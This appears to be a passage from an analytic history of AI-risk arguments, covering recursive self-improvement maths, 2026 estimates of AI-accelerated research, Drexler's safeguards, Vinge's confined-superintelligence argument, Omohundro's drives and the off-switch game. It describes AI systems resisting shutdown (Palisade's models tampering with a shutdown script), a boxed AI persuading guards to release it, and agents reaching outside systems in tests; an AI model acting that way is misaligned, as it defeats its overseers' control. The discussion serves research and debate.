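Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, an email to a stranger whom *Fortune* magazine had quoted praising the subject, fitted his calculation into six lines. The first line says that computers double in power every eighteen months. The second says the same thing with one extra word, "subjective". Yudkowsky was counting time as the researchers experience it. While humans do the research, a subjective month is an ordinary month. But once computers do it, a computer that runs twice as fast gets through eighteen months of work in nine, and the next doubling takes four and a half. The times add up to a finite total:

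$$1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + \dots = \frac{1.5}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 3 \text{ years}$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years, so Yudkowsky wrote that computing power "goes to infinity" three years after computers match human researchers.

To get a date, he put the brain at $10^{17}$ operations a second and the computers of 1996 at $10^{12}$. Closing that gap takes $\log_2 10^5 \approx 16.6$ doublings, or about 25 years at the ordinary rate, and so ends in late 2021. Adding three years gives late 2024, so his answer of "approximately 2025" follows from his assumptions. Computers improved a little faster than he assumed, and the fastest supercomputer passed $10^{17}$ operations a second in 2018. By his reasoning, computing power should have become infinite in 2021. The weak point was his assumption that a computer that matched a brain's operations could also match a researcher, since nobody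 in 2018 had software that could do a chip designer's job.

In the same message, Yudkowsky called the arguments "totally implausible" for two opposite reasons. They were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days, even if the arithmetic of doubling implies that it would. They were also too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. He presumably meant that bacteria stop growing when the food runs out, while an intelligent process might find more food or learn to do without it.

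### What decides between them

One equation covers both calculations. Let $C$ be whatever is growing, such as the number of replicators or the power of computers, and suppose that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC^{p}$$

where $k$ is a constant and the exponent $p$ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Each doubling then takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long as the one before. If $p$ is 1, that factor is 1 and growth is exponential, as in Drexler's bottle. If $p$ is 2, the factor is a half, as in Yudkowsky's email. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows how much depends on the exponent when the first doubling takes eighteen months.

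| Exponent $p$ | Time taken by the fifth doubling | Time until $C$ becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 years | never |
| 1 | 18 months | never |
| 1.1 | 14 months | 22 years |
| 1.5 | 4.5 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 5 weeks | 3 years |

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so in the last three rows the equation must stop being true before the date in the final column, though it can still be true for long enough to matter.

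Copying grows exponentially only if the copies work as fast as the original and the supply of materials keeps up. Yudkowsky's series requires considerably more: computers must do all the research, each doubling must take the same amount of research as the one before, and every other part of the process must speed up too.

Suppose research gets harder, so that each doubling needs $r$ times as much research as the last. Because the computers doing the research are also twice as fast, each doubling takes $r/2$ times as long as the last, and the total time is finite whenever $r$ is less than 2. The total is six years if $r$ is 1.5 and thirty years if $r$ is 1.9. If $r$ is exactly 2, every doubling takes eighteen months, and if $r$ is above 2, each takes longer than the last.

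Factories are a harder problem for the series. A chip plant takes around three months to process a batch of advanced chips, and faster thinking by designers doesn't speed up the etching. If every doubling needs a new batch, Yudkowsky's series runs into this limit at the fourth doubling. After that, computing power doubles every three months, or grows sixteenfold a year. This would transform the world, but the growth is exponential and doesn't become infinite at a particular date. Drexler's assemblers were supposed to remove the delay by building hardware in minutes, and design-ahead would have provided designs for them to build.

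### The argument on the Extropians' list

In September 1998 the Extropians spent two weeks discussing Vinge's claims about speed. Fifteen of the messages survive in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). The economist Robin Hanson asked why anyone expected faster processors to mean faster progress. He pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become much faster during the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

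Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to show up in the figures, but that once they made up most of it, problem-solving ability might grow as fast as computing power. Hanson replied that, even if this were true, the economy would double about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. At the time, the world economy took fifteen to twenty years to double.

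Hanson thought the best argument for explosive growth was one in Yudkowsky's web essay *Staring Into the Singularity*. It was a longer version of the calculation in the email and used two-year doublings. Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast computers improved. If it was everyone's, computers should have improved faster as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time. If it was only that of hardware researchers, doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, which he didn't believe either. He asked whether anybody had figures.

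*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, found that keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hanson was right, then, that adding researchers had not shortened the doubling time. But an 18-fold increase over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. With $r$ at 1.15, the series still converges, in about three and a half years instead of three. So the objection that ideas get harder to find doesn't defeat the 1996 sketch by itself, at least for chips. The unautomated parts of the work and the factories are more serious problems for it.

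In his reply, Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He wrote that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that a "Recursive Moore's Law" was not a plausible scenario because nothing justified assuming an endless eighteen-month doubling time or AIs with exactly human abilities. But he thought the growth in the sketch was too slow, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology could raise intelligence, human history would no longer be a guide. He then claimed, with much less support, that he could build a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years if he had as much computing power as a brain and something like the Manhattan Project. The Singularity, he predicted, would follow between an hour and a year later. He relied on Drexler for the hardware and admitted that he had only a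 good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology.

 

Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, made the point in the thread that now seems to have held up best. Chip designers already used computers to lay out and test their chips, he wrote, so each generation of chips was helping to design the next. This feedback loop, which was supposed to cause an explosion, had been running for years and had produced Moore's law. He expected computers to take over more of the work, but asked: "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

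Vinge took part through messages that Hanson forwarded. When asked to bet, he said the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff through finely distributed computer systems. The second most likely was that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend his opinions about speed.

In *Singularity*, another message in the thread, Yudkowsky (1998) expected AI to reach runaway growth before human enhancement did. He described enhancement as a two-stage cycle, in which technology improves people and people then improve the technology, whereas an AI that rewrites itself has only one stage. The surgical methods he proposed would also take years and have to begin in infancy.

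### Tools that improve tools

Hanson returned to his doubts in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He asked readers to imagine an investor considering UberTool, a company whose tools all help to improve one another. UberTool plans to keep its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

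Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved them. He argued that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

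Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. The tools helped Engelbart's team write and share documents, but the brains that did the inventing stayed the same. An AI that improved its own program would be improving the inventor. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about small insights, since an AI might need thousands of those too.

Hanson accepted that growth could become much faster. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of that size would shorten the doubling time to weeks or months. But growth within each period was roughly exponential, and he expected the next jump to spread through the whole economy instead of starting in one laboratory.

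Yudkowsky thought steady growth was the least likely result. He argued that if an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, its growth should either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth would require a very exact rate of diminishing returns, with $p$ almost exactly 1 in the equation. The mathematics is correct if $p$ never changes. In practice, $p$ can change as easy improvements run out, and a process with $p$ slightly below 1 can look steady for decades if people keep adding money and researchers.

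Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he tried to work out what evidence could settle it. He called the central quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds. One of his main examples was human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years, and he saw no sign that each improvement required more selection pressure than the last. This suggests that returns did not collapse on the way up to human intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, or about engineers, who search for designs in a different way. Yudkowsky presented the paper as a list of open problems and asked people on each side to write down their curves for these returns, so that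 some could be ruled out by checking them against history.

### Improvement without a self

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler described a different loop from the one he had proposed in 1986. He treated AI research as a collection of tasks, such as suggesting an algorithm, writing code, preparing data, running a training job and testing the result. Separate AI services could take over these tasks one at a time, and each service would make the next task easier to automate. Progress could become very fast without any single program understanding or rewriting itself, and people could still decide which services to build.

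This removes an assumption central to Yudkowsky's one-stage cycle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes recursive improvement as a process that can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure together. The arithmetic is the same either way, because the exponent describes the whole system. But a loop with many parts has more places where one slow part can delay the rest.

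A loop also needs gains that are recursive. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a gain as recursive only if the new system is better at improving systems than the old one was, so that the next step of similar size takes less work or the same resources allow a bigger step. Ordinary improvements are easily mistaken for recursive ones. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six American universities let a model edit some of the 27 billion numbers that store what it has learned. The best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, but every session started from the original model, so the gains never accumulated. Wen (2026) surveyed such work in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that nobody has yet shown reliably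 accelerating self-improvement.

### The loop in 2026

Today's loop involves software and chips, not assemblers or people with altered genes. AI systems write code, run experiments and help to train their successors, and they have begun to work on hardware. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports OpenAI's claim that AI improved a chip design by up to about 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area.

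Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) summarises a report that OpenAI released in November on how well its own agents complete research tasks. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of those to write code for running models. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

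These figures show AI doing more of the work, but they don't give the exponent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues show that Good's explosion need not follow even when machines can design better machines, if ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short. Their condition, which corresponds to $p$ being greater than 1, multiplies three quantities:

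$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first quantity is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third, and research effort has roughly tripled, so the ratio is about 1. The last, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the effect of better algorithms on capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate the effect at about 6.5. The middle quantity, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the extra research effort that comes from one more point on the index. For runaway growth, it has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent.

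There is hardly any direct evidence for that middle quantity, so they made a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff later said that a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, the gain is about 9 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold, but they also think the return per point is rising.

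Their model allows for growth spurts as well. Suppose that training an AI requires two processes that each use half the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. AI can then cut the total by at most half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach and leaves the higher ones. A contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives some idea of how hard the improvements beyond AI's reach are. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each 1 per cent taking roughly 16 hours of work, when the research group METR set six AI models to continue from a recent record. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions.

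In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the first detailed outside look at the loop inside a leading company, after 11 weeks of work with the company's private data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

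Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is more suspicious and notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch.

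Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15 per cent a point, productivity doubles every five points, so if the newer model scores less than five points above Mythos 5, the gain would meet the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. But people judge their own productivity badly. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. A twelvefold gain for one person also doesn't make the whole laboratory twelve times as productive, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

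Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so the possibility is serious. But a single doubling of the growth rate is consistent with several rows of the table above. If $p$ were 2, the rate would double again with every doubling of capability, and each rise would come sooner than the last. If AI has instead automated only the easy parts of research, the rate could settle at its new level until AI can do the harder parts.

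## How human control was expected to be lost

Fast growth alone does not take control away from people, since an economy could double every month while people still decided what it produced. Writers in the 1980s and 1990s gave several reasons for expecting people to lose control, and some of these could be right even if others are wrong. Drexler thought careful engineering could prevent the loss, and Vinge developed his argument partly in reply to him.

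### Drexler's safeguards

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that advanced AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. His first remedy was redundancy. He described a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables the bridge lasts about ten years, because it falls only if a second cable breaks before the crew has replaced the first. With ten cables it lasts more than ten million years. He did not show his working, but the figures fit a crew that replaces one cable at a time, at a rate of 365 a year. Six of the ten cables must then be broken at once, and the average wait in years is roughly

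$$\frac{365^5}{10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5} \approx 4.3 \times 10^7$$

The calculation assumes that one break does not make another more likely. If all ten cables have the same flaw, they may all snap in the same storm. Drexler knew this and recommended design diversity, in which several programmers solve the same problem independently and their programs vote on the answer. But programmers who work separately still make similar mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting can still catch many errors, but adding programs does not multiply safety the way the calculation assumes adding cables does.

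Drexler expected an AI to consist of many parts, some suggesting actions and others rejecting them, sometimes on ethical grounds, as a conscience does. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would also have more time to reconsider. People could use AI systems to check one another, and in a note at the back of the book he adds that only some of them need to be trustworthy, as long as those help to plan precautions against the rest. With the computer scientist Mark Miller, he was developing a system called Agora, in which many simple programs by different authors would sell each other services. No single group could easily take it over. He did not explain how to build a part that recognises an unethical suggestion, or how people would tell which systems to trust.

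Drexler proposed limited assemblers, which would make only a fixed range of products and copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Researchers who needed freely programmable assemblers would use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. The work space, no wider than a human hair, would sit inside layers of sensors and diamond, and a charge would burn the contents if anyone tried to break in. Researchers could take out designs as information, and the public would review them before anyone programmed limited assemblers to make the products.

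Drexler proposed "active shields" against machines that had already escaped control. These were automated defences that would work somewhat like white blood cells. Chapter 12 applies the idea to missiles. If a defence system fires only at massed flights of missiles, its owner can't use it to attack anyone. Drexler admitted that a shield against assemblers would be much harder to design than the machines it fought, just as an immune system is more complicated than a bacterium. Whoever built the first assemblers would therefore need a lead over everyone else, and could use it to have automated engineers do a million years' work on shields in one year. So the defence against assemblers depends on very fast AI that people can already trust.

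### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge took Drexler to be proposing that people control superhuman minds with rules or physical confinement. Chapters 11 and 12 propose something slightly different, with assemblers in the sealed laboratories and AI systems monitoring each other. But Vinge's objection still explains why sealing a mind in such a laboratory wouldn't work. The laboratory keeps matter in but lets information out. The design of a dangerous machine harms nobody until someone builds it, whereas a mind can influence people through what it chooses to tell them.

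Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with little access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that a prisoner with years to think could offer the masters "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

This requires the prisoner to want to leave and the masters to act on its advice. Masters who ignore all advice are safer, but they have little reason to keep the prisoner. The argument also assumes that time to think makes up for lack of information, which is more doubtful. If a master takes a minute to answer a question, a prisoner gets only two or three answers in five years of planning. Nobody can work out a stranger's weaknesses from so little, however long they think. A prisoner that had read a large library beforehand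 would be much better off, and one that stayed locked up for an ordinary year would have a million years to plan.

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested the idea by playing a confined AI in text conversations with people who were sure they would never release one. The first two let him out, but two later participants did not. He also kept the conversations secret, so the results show only that some people give in to a determined human. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test, which had nothing like a millionfold advantage in speed, had reached outside organisations' computer systems.

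Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them. Because people compete, they would favour the more dangerous machines. No machine has to escape or turn hostile for this to happen. But the premise that safety always reduces ability is open to question, because a slightly less clever machine that follows instructions may be worth more to its owner than a cleverer one that ignores them.

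Drexler argued that the democracies needed a lead large enough to proceed with caution, since a developer that is far enough ahead can take precautions even if they slow its work. Yet he also wrote that falling one day behind could be fatal once advanced AI or fast-copying assemblers existed. If a day matters that much, the leader will be under heavy pressure to skip precautions, and Vinge's pessimism seems better justified.

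### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge called the prisoner in the house "weakly superhuman", meaning a mind of human quality that runs very fast. He thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be about 58,000 years for the prisoner. A strongly superhuman mind would also think better. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would reach any human insight. He suspected that someone would have to rewire it first.

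Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to life after the Singularity. Strongly superhuman beings would exchange information far faster than speech allows. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, so the size of a self would change with the problem it was working on.

The distinction matters for confinement because a guard with enough time could think of any trick that a weakly superhuman prisoner might try, while a strongly superhuman one might use a trick that no guard could understand even afterwards. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch disputes that strongly superhuman minds are possible. He argues that people, unlike dogs, can understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and memory. If he is right, all superhumanity is weak, but the guards still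 wouldn't have the 58,000 years they would need to catch up.

Vinge wrote that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, but he did not assume that this loss of control would be a disaster. The machine might exterminate people or treat them well. He cited Good's proposed rule that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, but admitted it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. In his 2005 talk, he called the Singularity the most likely non-disaster.

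### Robots in a free market

Moravec expected robots to displace people through economic competition, without force. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the argument from Moravec's book *Robot*. The argument starts from the claim that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. Moravec wrote that when the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and push their prices beyond what people could pay.

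The fossil record is more complicated than this. South America's large marsupial-like predators seem to have died out before most of their northern counterparts arrived, and the opossum, a marsupial, spread north and now lives as far north as Canada. The economic argument doesn't depend on the fossil record, though. Suppose a robot can do a job for $1 an hour, including energy and repairs. No employer then has to pay a person more than about $1 an hour for the same work. If the robots' demand for land and energy has raised the cost of keeping a person alive to $3 per working hour, people can't live on their wages.

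Economists often reply that both sides can gain from trade even when one is worse at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. This shows that people would still have something to sell, but not that they could live on what they earned. Horses could pull carts as well in 1960 as in 1915, but over that period the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million to about 3 million.

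People, unlike horses, own property and vote. Someone who owns land that robot companies want will get richer as its price rises. Moravec thought governments could tax the robot industries and support people in high style, perhaps for a long time, and he wanted laws requiring those industries to be "nice". The argument therefore depends on whether people could still collect taxes and enforce property rights when robots did most of the work, including that of the police and the army. Joy reports that Moravec expected robots to succeed humans in the end.

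### Drifting into dependence

The argument that troubled Joy most came from a passage Kurzweil quoted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy learned only after turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in his reasoning.

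Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. People hand over more and more decisions because the machines get better results. Society becomes more complicated, until the decisions needed to keep it running are too difficult for any human. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". People lose control this way without deliberately giving up power or having machines seize it.

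Even if people kept control, Kaczynski expected a tiny elite to run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. The elite might kill everybody else, reduce the birth rate until they died out, or keep them fed and amused like domestic animals. Drexler had described much the same danger in 1986. He wrote that states have always needed people as workers, but a state with assemblers and advanced AI could discard them. Unlike Kaczynski, he concluded that no oppressive state should be allowed to build these technologies first.

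The dependence argument is weakest where it moves from needing machines to obeying them. A city can't turn off its water supply, but its residents can replace the company that runs it, because other engineers understand pumps. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people also stop understanding the machines. Drexler would answer that one AI system could check another. That could help, but voters who understood neither system would have to rely on one system's assessment of the other.

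Joy also asked Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This would not answer Kaczynski's argument, because getting used to each small change is how people would drift into dependence on machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops a similar worry. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that they will have less reason to do so as AI takes over those roles.

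These arguments differ in how fast change must be. Drexler's fear that one state would gain decisive power depends on a sudden breakthrough, because rivals would otherwise catch up. Vinge's argument about confining a machine requires it to be far ahead of its guards, and a sudden jump would leave them no chance to practise on weaker machines. Moravec's argument about markets, Kaczynski's about a drift into dependence on machines, and the argument about competition between safe and unsafe machines need no jump. If growth is steady instead of explosive, these last three arguments still apply, although people would have more time to change their laws.

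### The argument from goals

The earlier writers said little about what a machine would want. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves in the locked house. Most people would want to get out, but a machine might not care where it was. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason why it would. He argued that an AI with harmless goals could still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

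A system that pursues a goal will do better if it can model its own workings and improve them. To improve itself without changing its goal, it needs a precise statement of that goal. Omohundro expected this to be a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The system would then try to stop anyone from changing the function, because a later version with a different goal would no longer work towards the present one. It would also try to avoid damage, since a broken machine cannot pursue its goal, and to acquire resources, since most goals are easier to reach with more of them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had imagined a machine that set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and used up the Earth to build computers for the proof.

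Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, nobody can count on a superintelligence to work out what is right and then do it, which Yudkowsky had once expected to happen. The instrumental convergence thesis, a general form of Omohundro's claim, holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for achieving almost any final goal.

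Even together, the two theses don't imply that people will lose control. That conclusion also requires showing that designers will fail to give the machine acceptable goals, and that the machine could win if people tried to stop it. The earlier arguments still matter for the last point, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its makers, or runs the industries they depend on, would be hard to stop.

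### Would a machine have such drives?

Some critics deny that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that highly capable systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understands a moral truth is moved to act on it, which would rule out a superintelligence with monstrous goals. Bostrom avoids this objection by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have all these skills, fully understand morality and still ignore it. Critics object that the definition assumes what he set out to prove. That may be fair as philosophy, but a machine that plans extremely well towards a bad goal is dangerous whether or not it counts as intelligent.

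Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, summarises Omohundro's argument as the claim that for such systems the goal always justifies the means, so a system meant to win at chess would threaten anything in its way, including people. Existing chess programs don't behave like this because they search through legal moves, and nothing in the search represents electricity, rival computers or the person who might unplug them. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can model the wider world, including themselves, and plan actions in it.

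Mathematicians can test part of the argument without building a machine. Suppose a machine can reach only one outcome if someone switches it off, but nine others if it stays on. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its goal, it must stay on to reach that goal in nine cases out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But designers don't choose goals at random, and the result concerns machines that pursue their goals perfectly. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires tend to preserve those desires and keep their options open, but have no general tendency to gather resources. He concluded that this gave at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

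A machine that is unsure of its goal may also have a reason to let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let $U$ be the value to a person of something a robot is considering, and let switching the robot off be worth zero. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person knows the value of $U$ and chooses well, the expected result is at least as good as anything the robot could choose alone:

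$$E[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(E[U], 0)$$

Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth $-10$. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 6. The robot loses this reason to defer if it becomes certain of $U$, or if it believes the person chooses badly enough.

Experiments with language models give Omohundro's argument some support. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut them down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the script, sometimes even after the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. They may have done this because a shutdown would stop them from finishing the problems, as Omohundro predicted. Alternatively, their training may have rewarded them for getting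 round obstacles, in which case they could behave this way without any plan to protect themselves.

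## Self-replication as a danger shared by genes, nanomachines and robots

A weed can take over a garden by making more weeds, even though it has no goals or awareness of the gardener. In the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he grouped as GNR, would all produce things that copy themselves. He contrasted them with a bomb, which goes off only once.

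### From one copy to mass destruction

Joy feared that genetic engineers might create a plague, by accident or on purpose, and that nanotechnologists might release "grey goo", self-copying assemblers that consume the living world. Drexler had warned in 1986 that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Joy also thought that once somebody had built one intelligent robot, it would be only a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

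Self-replication matters because it makes mass destruction possible without a large effort. A state has to build a hundred bombs to destroy a hundred cities, but someone with the right technology has to build only one replicator. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected the GNR technologies to require only knowledge, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies to sell, so the knowledge would spread until small groups, or even individuals, could do damage that previously only states could do.

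It is doubtful that knowledge alone would enable people to build these technologies. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Much laboratory skill comes from practice rather than documents. In the case of nanotechnology, nobody even knew how to build a self-replicating machine.

Joy's argument about machine intelligence depended on advances in computer hardware. He had helped to design microprocessors and expected chips to reach their physical limits in about 2010. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of individual molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years, and that by 2030 people could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that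 might be enough for an intelligent robot. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, so over thirty years he was extending Moore's law at one doubling every eighteen months.

The same news persuaded Joy that assemblers were likely within twenty years. That didn't follow, because a molecule that works as a switch can't build anything. No assembler had been built when the twenty years ended in 2020. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected Joy's other inference. In excerpts published by the Foresight Institute as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he objected that faster chips won't necessarily become smarter, let alone start to copy themselves.

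The plague and the grey goo don't depend on intelligent machines, and would be just as dangerous if computers had stopped improving in 2000. An intelligent robot would be dangerous mainly because of what it could work out and do, and its ability to copy itself would add to that. So self-replication, which Joy thought all three technologies shared, explains the danger of genetic engineering and nanotechnology much better than it explains the danger of robots.

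### Giving up the knowledge

Joy considered two other responses to the danger. People could colonise space, but they would probably take their problems with them, and most of humanity would stay behind. Engineers could build the active shields that Drexler had proposed, but a shield designed to destroy replicators throughout the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Joy therefore settled on relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

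His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. He thought the decision made the country safer, because such weapons take great effort to invent but are easy for others to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for GNR, since the civilian and military uses of these technologies are hard to separate. Inspectors would need unprecedented access to private companies, which would threaten trade secrets and personal privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

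The Biological Weapons Convention supports Joy's case less than he thought. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after signing it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections, partly to protect its companies' confidential information. Joy had foreseen this conflict between inspections and commercial secrecy. The convention also bans weapons but not knowledge, so its members still study dangerous germs to make vaccines, whereas Joy wanted some research to stop altogether.

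### Kurzweil's reply and another from Xerox

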